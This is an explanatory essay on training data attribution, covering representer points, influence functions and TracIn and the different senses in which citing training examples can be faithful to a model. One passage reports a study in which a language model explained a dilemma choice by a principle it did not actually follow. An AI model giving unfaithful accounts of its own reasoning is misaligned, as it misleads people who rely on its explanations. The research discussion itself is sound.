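# When explanations that cite training examples are faithful to the model

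## What is an explanation by training examples, and how is one produced?

An example-based explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by citing items from the model's training data, whereas many other explanations highlight parts of the input, such as the pixels or words that mattered most. Each cited item usually comes with a score. Researchers call the general task of computing such scores training data attribution, and they use it to find mislabelled data, debug models and trace where a language model learned a fact.

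In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) took an existing image-recognition network and trained it further on labelled photographs of animals until it named the right animal in more than 90 percent of test images. The network got 15 of the 181 antelope photographs in the test set wrong, and for 12 of those it answered "deer". For each of the 12, they computed which training images had pushed the score for "antelope" down the most. The same four images ranked near the top every time. All four show antelopes but are labelled as other animals, including zebra and elephant.

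Yeh and colleagues attribute the network's failure on real antelopes to the labels on those pictures, which they say trained it to discount a small antelope whenever a bigger animal shares the frame. They suggest removing such images or letting one image carry several labels. Their explanation implies that the network would have answered differently if trained on different images. They inferred this from the scores and from looking at the pictures, and their account of the case reports no retraining with the four images relabelled or removed. The four images also count against "antelope" rather than for "deer", so at most they explain why the network did not answer "antelope". They do not explain why it answered "deer" instead of "moose".

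### The vocabulary of training

A classifier is a formula with very many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in an image's pixels and computes one score per class, which a last step, the final activation, turns into probabilities. A neural network computes the scores in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that reaches the final layer holds the features of the input. The final layer computes each class's score by multiplying every feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results.

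Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that says how wrong the model is on one example. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "antelope" a probability of 0.5 on a photograph of an antelope, the loss is about 0.7; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The average loss over all training examples makes up most of the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small. Developers often add a weight penalty, also called L2 regularisation, which grows with the square of each weight. It discourages large weights and so makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of individual examples. Yeh and colleagues penalise only the final layer, which gives:

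training objective = average loss over the training examples + λ × sum of the squared final-layer weights

Here λ is a constant that sets how strong the penalty is.

The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases slightly. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient again and repeats, usually with a small batch of examples for each step. Each training example has its own gradient, so we can picture each example as pulling the parameters towards values that lower its loss. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the whole objective is zero, because the pulls from the examples and the penalty cancel. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that even the final layer of a network seldom reaches a stationary point by the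 end of ordinary training.

The Hessian describes curvature, meaning how the gradient, or slope, changes as the parameters move. It is a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. Curvature matters because the same pull shifts the parameters a long way in directions where curvature is low and hardly at all where it is high. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so methods that need one have to approximate it.

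### Five ways to score a training example

All the methods take one input and the training set and return one number per training example, which is how Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) define data attribution in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that means 50,000 numbers. The explanation a person sees is the few training examples with the highest or lowest numbers. Five families of methods produce these numbers in quite different ways.

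Similarity search is the simplest method. It takes the new input, the training set and a measure of distance, and returns the closest training examples. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, phrase the resulting explanation as "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". User studies have generally found this format more convincing than others, according to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, though a convincing explanation can still misdescribe the model. If the search compares raw pixels, the model plays no part, and any other model trained on the same photographs would get the same explanation. If it compares final-layer features, it shows which images the network represents similarly. Neither version checks whether the returned examples changed the model during training.

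Representer methods also compare final-layer features, but they weight each training example's similarity to the new input by how strongly that example's loss still pushes on each class score. The product is the representer value. For a given class, these values add up to the model's score before the final activation, provided that the final layer has a weight penalty and is at a stationary point. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds of preparation and then a tenth of a second per test image, against an average of 267 seconds for influence functions. A training example's weight is the same for every test image. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that examples with a large loss therefore tend to dominate, and that test images from one class end up with nearly identical lists. The recurrence of the same four pictures across all 12 mistakes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks,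 since they may well rank just as high for antelopes that the network classified correctly.

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the model had never been trained on a particular example. Koh and Liang (2017) took the technique from robust statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. It uses the gradient of the loss on the test example, the gradient of the loss on the training example, and the Hessian at the end of training to estimate how the test loss would change if the training example got slightly more or less weight. This result can be scaled up to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing the example. Influence can differ greatly from similarity. With a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of 7s that made the model less likely to recognise a test image of a 7, although a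 comparison of pixels had counted every 7 as helpful.

Trajectory-based attribution follows the training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which estimates how much of the fall in test loss over training each training example accounts for. It uses checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), the step sizes, and the gradients of the training and test examples at each checkpoint. Unlike removal-based methods, TracIn doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one may change nothing, in which case a removal-based score for each copy is close to zero. The checkpoint version of TracIn gives both copies the same score, which can be large.

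One can also retrain the model without an example and compare its outputs with those of the original model. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. This works for any kind of model and needs neither gradients nor a Hessian, but a full set of scores for CIFAR-10 would take at least 50,001 training runs. In practice it would take more, because training starts from random values and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same data therefore differ, and it takes repeated runs to tell the effect of one deletion from noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two related methods that take less computation. Datamodels come from training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples each subset contained. An example's coefficient is its score. TRAK replaces most of that retraining with gradients from a small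 number of trained models, each of which it treats as approximately linear.

For language models, the families mostly do not pick out the same examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. They grouped the methods by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or plain word overlap. Rankings agreed moderately within a group and little across groups, and this pattern held across models. They left out retraining because it takes too much computation, so the comparison cannot establish which ranking is right. They conclude that the groups capture different notions of influence. This fits the descriptions above, since a nearest neighbour, a term in a sum and the predicted effect of a deletion are different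 quantities, with little reason to coincide.

### Examples that count for and against

A positive example for a class raises the model's score for that class, and a negative example lowers it. Yeh and colleagues call these excitatory and inhibitory examples. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, their method returned other grizzly bears as positive examples. For a rhinoceros, the negative examples included elephants and zebras, which look somewhat like a rhinoceros but have other labels. The negative list is arguably more informative, because most people expect an explanation to list supporting cases, but it is also easier to misread.

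Many methods, however, score a training example's effect on the loss, not on a class score. Pruthi and colleagues call a training example a proponent if it reduces the loss on the test example and an opponent if it increases that loss. When the model is right, a positive example for its answer is also a proponent, because a higher score for the predicted class means a lower loss. This can fail when the model is wrong. A training image that raised the score for "deer" on one of the misclassified antelopes would be a positive example for the model's answer, but also an opponent, because it raises the loss measured against the true label. The four images in the antelope case are opponents as well, since they lower the score for the true label.

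The meaning of a score's sign also varies between papers. In the formulas of Koh and Liang, and of Zhu and Cangelosi, a positive number marks a harmful example, because giving it more weight increases the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign and measures the loss against the label that the model predicted, right or wrong. A positive score there means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its answer. The句 "This example had a positive influence" therefore has little meaning unless the reader knows which quantity the example influenced and for which label.

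### Examples that merely resemble the input

Some displays, such as prototypes, look just like example-based explanations but don't indicate what produced the output. Prototypes are typical members of a class or dataset, and Poché and colleagues note that developers mostly select them without using the model. A typical antelope can show a person what the label "antelope" covers, but not why a particular network missed 15 antelopes. Prototype networks are an exception because developers build them to classify an input by comparing it with prototypes, so the prototypes are part of the computation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) therefore lists them separately from methods that explain a model after training.

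The documents that a chatbot cites beside its answer are another kind. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training sources that influenced it. In the paper's running example, a model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page that gives the same figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on that page. Conversely, attribution methods sometimes flag training documents whose content is unrelated to the answer. A citation helps a person check whether the answer is true, but it helps little in working out why the model produced it or how to correct the model when it is wrong.

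Similarity search falls between the two. It draws on the training data, as contributive attribution does, but selects examples by resemblance rather than influence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that, for image generators, removing a training picture that looks like the output would not necessarily have changed the output. Resemblance and influence sometimes coincide, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that an exact match to the output combined with strong influence on it could serve as a criterion for memorisation.

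## What would make such an explanation faithful, and faithful to what?

An explanation is faithful when what it implies about the model is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Their definition of faithfulness is hard to apply to cited examples, because a list of examples with scores is not by itself a statement that could be true or false.

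Suppose a reader learns that four mislabelled images pushed down the score for "antelope" in the network that failed to recognise antelopes. The reader might take this as an additive claim, that the score is a sum in which those images are large negative terms. They might also take it as a counterfactual claim, that deleting the images would raise the score, or as a predictive claim, that the network will make the same mistake on other photographs of a small antelope beside a bigger animal. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

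### Adding up, changing the data and predicting the model

An additive claim is true if the contributions of all training examples sum to the output, or to some change in it. Pruthi and colleagues define an idealised version of TracIn for which this holds exactly. It assumes that each training step uses one example, measures the loss on a test photograph before and after every step, and credits the difference to the example used. If the loss starts at 2.3 and three steps take it to 1.5, then 1.7, then 0.4, the credits are 0.8, −0.2 and 1.3. They sum to 1.9, the total fall in loss, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its examples. The practical version of TracIn uses gradients to do this, so its credits sum only approximately to the total fall in loss.

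Requiring credits to sum to the model's output is a weak test on its own. Dividing the output equally among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would satisfy it without revealing which images mattered. TracIn's credits are far more informative, but they don't establish a counterfactual claim either, because two copies of a photograph can each receive a large credit even if deleting one would change little.

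A counterfactual claim is true if the stated change to the training data would change the output by the stated amount. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) score each training example by how the loss on a test example responds to a slight change in that training example's weight, tracking the effect through every step of training. To predict the effect of removing examples, they add up those examples' scores and reverse the sign. The same scores can be used for any removal, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the predictions as near-perfect. But a method can predict removals accurately without dividing the loss among the training examples. The sum of all the scores is the rate at which the loss would change if every training example gained weight at once, which generally differs from the loss itself.

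Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the predictive claim and call an explanation faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested language models' written explanations of their own answers, not cited training examples. A second model saw a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, such as a patient record that differed in one or two details. It then predicted the first model's answer to the similar question, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations reduced prediction errors by between 11 and 37 percent. Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women and said it did so on the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

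An explanation can help an observer predict what the model will do without listing contributions that can be summed or forecasting the effect of retraining. A forecast about retraining can also be correct but of little use for prediction. For example, knowing that deleting one image would raise the loss by 0.002 helps an observer very little in guessing how the model will classify the next photograph.

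### Why a convincing list can still be unfaithful

None of these claims depends on whether people find the list convincing. The predictive claim involves an observer, but it depends on whether the observer's forecasts are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns from human-written justifications and then writes its own for a model's decisions. The text may be very plausible, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the model reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

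With cited examples, plausibility usually means that the examples look relevant. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that influence functions tend to return atypical or misclassified training examples that have little to do with the test input, and it proposes a modified score that returns more intuitive examples. But an odd-looking list is not evidence that the scores are wrong, since an outlier may have moved the parameters more than any typical example did. The paper suggests that a data scientist who suspects bad data may want to see both lists.

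Conversely, the antelope explanation is highly plausible, because anyone can see that the labels are wrong, but the four pictures would look just as convincing if the scores were mistaken. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) conclude that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together. They add that a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is flawed. The only way to find out is to check the explanation's claim against the model.

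### The procedure, the run and the finished model

"The model" can also refer to different things. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three settings by what the analyst has access to, and points out that what is being explained changes with the setting.

| What the analyst has | What the analyst can do | What the scores describe |
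|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm | Retrain on changed data | The training procedure |
| Checkpoints and details such as step sizes | Trace examples through the recorded steps | One training run |
| Only the final parameters | Measure how the model responds to further changes | The finished model |

Because runs on the same data differ, retraining shows the analyst only what the training procedure does on average. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error in predicting a run's outcome into error from the attribution method and variation between runs on identical data, which no method can predict from the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to Data Shapley, a method that scores each example by retraining on many subsets of the data. The method gives the same scores for every model that the training algorithm produces from a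 dataset. If two models trained on the same photographs classify an antelope differently, these scores cannot explain why.

To explain one run, the analyst has to hold the randomness fixed. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a leave-one-out effect for a single run as the change in final loss from removing an example from the one step that used it, with the starting values and the order of all other data unchanged. Under this definition, two identical documents can have different effects if one came early in training and the other late. For instance, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow it. Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they always give identical documents the same score.

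Often an analyst has only the finished model, as when someone downloads published weights. Wei and colleagues argue that the analyst then can't measure what each example contributed during training. They ask instead how sensitive the finished model is to an example, meaning how differently it would develop if it trained further with the example or without it.

Ilyas and Engstrom confusingly call their approach "single-model" attribution. They explain one particular model, but they ask how it would have turned out on different training data. Answering that requires the whole training run, so someone who has only the finished model can't use the method.

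### Do scores from earlier checkpoints describe the final model?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, argue that TracIn is not faithful because it draws on earlier checkpoints. They define faithfulness by distance. Write θ for the finished parameters and θ′ for any other parameters that enter the calculation. Then θ′ is "δ-faithful" (delta-faithful) to θ if

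distance between θ′ and θ ≪ δ < 1

and a method is more faithful the smaller its δ. Influence functions take every gradient at θ itself, so Zhang and colleagues count them as faithful. TracIn adds up products of gradients from checkpoints that may lie far from θ, so its δ has no limit. They suggest that it is faithful to the data rather than to the model. Their alternative takes several small training steps away from the finished model, each with a different random batch, and adds up the gradient products at those nearby points. If gradients change smoothly, they will be close to the gradients at θ.

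Summing a training example's influence over the whole run mixes any help it gave at one stage with any harm it did at another, so the total may not match the example's effect on the final network. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn, because the network now had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern over time.

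Even so, the definition tests the wrong thing, because it restricts where the gradients come from but doesn't require the scores to be right. Someone could reverse the sign of every score, so that helpful examples appear harmful, and the method would be just as δ-faithful. Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to behaviour. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, can change the parameters a lot without changing any output.

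The argument also fails for additive claims. In the idealised version of TracIn, the credits sum to the initial loss minus the final loss, and the final loss is a property of the finished model. This equality holds only because the sum includes every training step. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) likewise derives an exact expression for the trained model's output by following the actual path of training.

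For counterfactual claims, the evidence favors methods that use more of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained with the randomness fixed. Their method, which follows the whole run, predicted losses that had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. This does not vindicate TracIn, because their method tracks how each later step amplifies or cancels an example's effect, and TracIn leaves that out. That omission, rather than the use of early checkpoints, makes TracIn a weak guide to the effect of removing examples.

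A drawback of staying close to the finished model is that an example's gradient is tiny once the network fits it well, even if the network learned a great deal from it earlier. Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the last checkpoint alone can be noisy. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched their full-run scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, although this comparison treats TracIn's own scores as the standard. δ-faithfulness is therefore a sensible requirement for someone asking how the finished model would react to a small further step, but a poor one for someone asking how the model came to be as it is.

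### Two methods can disagree without either being wrong

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a general lesson from recent work: separate the quantity that a method should estimate from the approximation used to estimate it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn this into a formal definition. An analyst has to make three choices before "influence" has a value:

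- **Behaviour:** the number to explain, such as the loss, the score for one class, or that score's lead over the best rival class.
- **Intervention:** what happens to the training example, such as deletion or extra weight.
- **Counterfactual training process:** how the change produces a new model, such as full retraining or a single gradient step from the existing model.

The influence of a training example is then

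behaviour of the counterfactual model − behaviour of the original model

averaged over any randomness. Li and colleagues call the three choices together a specification. If two methods estimate different quantities, their disagreement is specification mismatch. If a method misses the quantity it set out to estimate, that is approximation error.

To separate the two, they needed a model for which they could calculate influence almost exactly. They trained a single-layer classifier with a weight penalty on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Its training objective has only one minimum, and they trained it until the gradient was practically zero. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 candidate training images, changing one part of the specification at a time. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same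 order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and class score | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Deletion and very small extra weight (0.00001) | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Deletion and large extra weight (0.1) | 0.771 |
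| Process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Process | One gradient step and settling at a new minimum | 0.043 |

The hard margin is the class score minus the highest score of any other class. The soft margin is a monotonic function of the loss, so those two rankings must be identical. A tau of 0.408 means the loss and the class score put about 70 percent of pairs in the same order. With a tau of 0.043, the last two rankings agree on about 52 percent of pairs, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

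People who read an explanation see only the top of the list. The loss and the class score shared 79 percent of their top 50 images, so switching between them would change a typical display less than one would expect from their tau. Deletion and the large extra weight had a higher tau but shared only 59 percent. Even the two nearly unrelated rankings shared 38 percent, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

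The lowest figure is based on an approximation. To compute the response at a new minimum, Li and colleagues added 0.01 to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it, a step known as damping. But damping generally makes this response more like a plain gradient step, so it probably did not create the disagreement.

They repeated the comparisons with a small network on CIFAR-10 and found similar values for behaviour and process. But deletion and extra weight now gave unrelated rankings, with taus of −0.052 and 0.060. That result is harder to interpret because such a network has no single minimum to return to and the reference values are less certain.

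Li and colleagues isolated approximation error by holding the specification fixed. Rankings from first-order estimates diverged from the exact rankings as the gradient step or the extra weight grew. The estimate stayed accurate only for the class score after one gradient step, because that score changes in proportion to the parameters in this classifier.

Two methods can therefore produce different lists for the same output without either being wrong. This may partly explain the poor agreement that Schoenegger and Roth found between groups of methods for language models. When two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one of them must be inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

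Li and colleagues show that plain similarity between features is also an exact influence, if one invents a suitable intervention. Theirs is a single training step that raises the model's output on the training example, whatever its label. Most scores are probably the right answer to some contrived question, so a score should be judged by whether it answers the reader's question.

Attribution methods can miss the examples a developer is looking for if the developer picks the wrong behaviour to explain. Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations taken from different questions. They then scored how well several attribution methods picked out each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.1. The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when the behaviour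 was the model's preference for an answer, but only between 0.11 and 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation text. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations, where one gradient-based method scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer's lead over the other answers.

The same choice arises with the antelopes. To learn why the network preferred "deer", one would have to explain how much higher it scored "deer" than "antelope", and that explanation might well cite different photographs.

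### How to choose between conflicting criteria

Researchers have run into the same difficulty with explanations that score or select parts of the input. One common criterion, comprehensiveness, requires the model's score to fall when someone deletes the selected words. Another, sufficiency, requires the score to stay high when only those words remain. In a review that calls a film "wonderful" and "delightful", the word "wonderful" may be enough for a positive verdict, yet deleting it may change little because "delightful" is still there. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two criteria, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

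They think faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but leaves open what the explanation asserts, which comparisons should test it, and how to combine the results. They propose to settle these points by looking at what the explanation is meant to explain, what rules govern it, and what purpose it serves. They do not think that one criterion is correct and the rest are faulty measurements of it.

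Their test case is the notice US lenders must send giving the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified. The notice has to explain why the lender refused credit instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

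Effects that depend on several factors at once are harder to attribute. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Dividing the joint effect equally gives 2 points to each of its causes, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the borrowing would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this example, but it fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and both faults score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave this conflict open, and ask anyone who divides joint effects to justify doing so by the purpose of the notice.

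Their analysis excludes tests that retrain the model, but the reasoning carries over to training examples. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting either one may change nothing, as with the two faults. A developer deciding whether to delete one copy needs to know that. But someone who wants to know which pictures led the network to recognise an antelope, perhaps to pay the photographer, needs a score that gives the pair credit.

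## Why does an exact decomposition need a stationary point?

A representer explanation is additive, so anyone can test it by adding up the representer values and comparing the total with the model's score. Yeh and colleagues begin their proof that the two are equal by assuming that the gradient is zero.

### Deriving the sum

Take a single class. Let Θ be the final layer's weights for that class, f_i the features of training example i, and n the number of training examples. The class score for example i is Θ·f_i, meaning each weight times its feature, added up. Let g_i be the rate at which the example's loss rises as this score rises. At a stationary point, the average pull of the examples cancels the pull of the penalty:

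(1/n) Σ g_i f_i + 2λΘ = 0

The first term contains f_i because a small change in a weight changes the score in proportion to the matching feature. The second term is the derivative of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Solving for Θ gives

Θ = Σ α_i f_i, where α_i = −g_i / (2λn)

so the weights are themselves a weighted sum of the training features. Multiplying both sides by the features f of a new input gives

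Θ·f = Σ α_i (f_i·f)

The left side is the model's score for the new input, and each term on the right is one training example's representer value.

With the usual classification loss, g_i is the probability that the model gives the class, minus 1 if the example has that label. Suppose there are 50,000 training images and λ is 0.001, so 2λn is 100. If the model gives "antelope" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with that label, the photograph's α for "antelope" is 0.001. If the probability is 0.01, α is 0.0099, about ten times as large. If the model gives "antelope" a probability of 0.3 for a photograph labelled "zebra", that photograph's α for "antelope" is −0.003. Images that the model fits badly therefore get the largest coefficients.

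Older representer theorems concern the best possible solution to a restricted type of problem, and training a deep network can't be expected to find the best possible weights. Yeh and colleagues need only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so their result holds at any local minimum and even at a saddle point, where the objective curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They state the theorem for a stationary point of the whole network, but the proof uses only the gradient for the final layer. One can therefore freeze the other layers and train only the final one, which is much easier because that problem has a single minimum. Pruthi and colleagues point out that extending the method to lower layers is harder, partly because a stationary point is harder to compute there.

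The penalty has to be positive because the second step divides by 2λ. Without a penalty, the first equation would only require the examples' gradients to sum to zero, and it would have no separate Θ term to solve for. There may also be no stationary point, because if some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further.

### The error when the gradient is not zero

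Suppose training stops early, so that the left side of the first equation equals some residual gradient r instead of zero. Yeh and colleagues don't analyse this case, but one can carry r through their proof:

Θ·f = Σ α_i (f_i·f) + (r·f) / (2λ)

The last term is part of the score but can't be attributed to any training example. Its size is at most |r||f|/(2λ), where the bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. If λ is 0.001, |r| is 0.001 and |f| is 10, the sum can differ from the score by as much as 5. An error of 5 in one class's score changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 150. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with the same λ and |f|, the length of the residual gradient, |r|, would have to be below 0.00002.

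This is a worst case, reached only when r and f point in the same or opposite directions. The error would be zero if they were at right angles, but r is partly made up of training features, so there is little reason to expect that when the new photograph resembles the training photographs.

The error grows as the penalty shrinks. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) seem to have run into this problem in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, where they used the representer sum as a baseline for their own method. They trained one network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, with λ set to 0.00001 and five passes through the training data, and another to recognise handwritten digits, with λ set to 0.1 and ten passes. They then tried to rebuild each network's outputs from a sum over 100 patients or 1,000 digits. R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing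 the average output, was about −7 for the digits and about −66 million for the cancer patients, with large variation between runs.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest two causes: the networks were probably not at a stationary point, and the sum covered only some of the training examples. The pulls of a random subset generally don't cancel the penalty, even when those of the full training set do. Their experiment can't separate the two causes, because both produce a leftover that the formula divides by 2λ. This division multiplies any leftover by 50,000 in the cancer network but only by 5 in the digit network, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results, although the tasks also differ. Dropout, which both networks used, may have added to the error. It randomly switches off some features during training, so training minimised a slightly different objective from the one in the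 theorem.

A larger λ would reduce the error, but it can make the model less accurate. The digit network classified 94 to 96 percent of test images correctly with the penalty and more than 99 percent without it. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, say that the penalty does not reduce accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues penalised every layer, however, so their result doesn't show that penalising only the final layer would reduce accuracy as much.

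### How close to zero did Yeh and colleagues get?

Yeh and colleagues say that the method needs a stationary point "with high precision". After ordinary training, they recommend training the final layer further using either gradient descent with line search or L-BFGS. Line search tries several step sizes at each step and keeps one that lowers the objective enough. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature, which lets it take longer steps where the objective is flat. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect poor estimates without this extra training.

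To check the sum, Yeh and colleagues took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and refitted its final layer with λ set to 0.001. For many training and test images, they added up the representer values, turned the totals into probabilities and compared them with the refitted network's probabilities. The correlation was almost 1, and the procedure took less than a minute.

That rules out failures as bad as those of Crabbé and colleagues, but it is a weak test of exactness, because large errors in the scores can barely change the probabilities. If the right class leads its only serious rival by 10 points, its probability is 0.99995. If the sum understates that lead by 5 points, the probability is still 0.993, and the two probabilities would look the same on a graph. Most of the images in the check had probabilities close to 0 or 1, where this problem is worst. Reporting the largest gap between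 the sum and the score, or the length of the residual gradient, would have been more informative and taken almost no extra work.

Yeh and colleagues put λ in front of the penalty, but Hammoudeh and Lowd put λ/2, so the coefficients in their version are −g_i/(λn). Using λ from one convention in the formula from the other also makes the total wrong by a factor of two, even at an exact stationary point.

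### An example with two training points

A made-up model with one weight, Θ, shows how stopping training early can change an explanation. For an input with feature f and target y, the model's output is Θf and its loss is ½(Θf − y)². The penalty is λΘ², with λ = 0.5. The first training point has feature 1 and target 1, and the second has feature 2 and target 1. The gradient of the training objective is 3.5Θ − 1.5, which is zero at Θ = 3/7. For a new input with feature 1, the representer values are (1 − Θ)/2 for the first point and 1 − 2Θ for the second.

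| | First point | Second point | Sum | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to the optimum, Θ = 3/7 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Stopped at Θ = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

At Θ = 0.3 the residual gradient is −0.45. Since 2λ is 1 here, the error term is also −0.45, which equals 0.30 − 0.75.

The ranking of the two points also changes during training. The second point has the larger feature, so it contributes more to the gradient at first, and the model fits it sooner. If training starts from Θ = 0, the second point ranks first until Θ reaches 1/3. At Θ = 0.3, training has achieved 91 percent of the possible reduction in the objective, yet an explanation would still rank the wrong point first. Comparing the total with the output would reveal the problem, but a person who sees only the top-ranked examples can't make that comparison.

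### Many different lists have the same sum

Even at the optimum, the sum does not determine its terms. In the two-point example, the contributions 0.286 and 0.143 add up to the output, but so do 0 and 0.429, or 1 and −0.571. Each pair comes from coefficients that produce the same weight, so those coefficients also give the right total for every other input. Checking the sum on more inputs would therefore not help to choose between them.

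Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove a general version of this in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. Whenever the features of some training examples are combinations of the features of others, one can change the coefficients without changing the function. This is normal in deep learning. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, there are at least 49,488 independent ways to change the coefficients for a class without changing any score.

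They choose the coefficients from the gradient of the loss, because these show how sensitive the loss on each example is to the model's prediction for it. That is a good reason to prefer them, but it is unrelated to whether the terms add up. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar also list five other properties that an explanation should have, such as that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. They prove that any explanation with all five must multiply a coefficient for the training example by a measure of its similarity to the new input. The analyst still has to choose the measure, which could compare final-layer features or gradients for the whole network, and different choices generally produce different lists of training examples.

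Sometimes the gradient doesn't determine a unique decomposition either. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to other penalties, including one common in recommender systems. For that penalty, it derives two different decompositions, both exact and both with the same coefficients. If the model predicts how a user will rate a film, and each training example is one user's rating of one film, the formulas imply that the first decomposition credits only other users' ratings of the same film, and the second only the same user's ratings of other films. The two explanations therefore need not share any training examples. Tsai, Yu and colleagues suggest averaging when there are several decompositions, which gives a single answer, but not one that is more correct than either decomposition.

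A similar problem affects explanations that divide an output among input variables. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) derives an exact sum for models built from decision trees, but warns that the individual contributions depend on how the model is written, not just on the function it computes.

### A share of the sum is not the effect of removal

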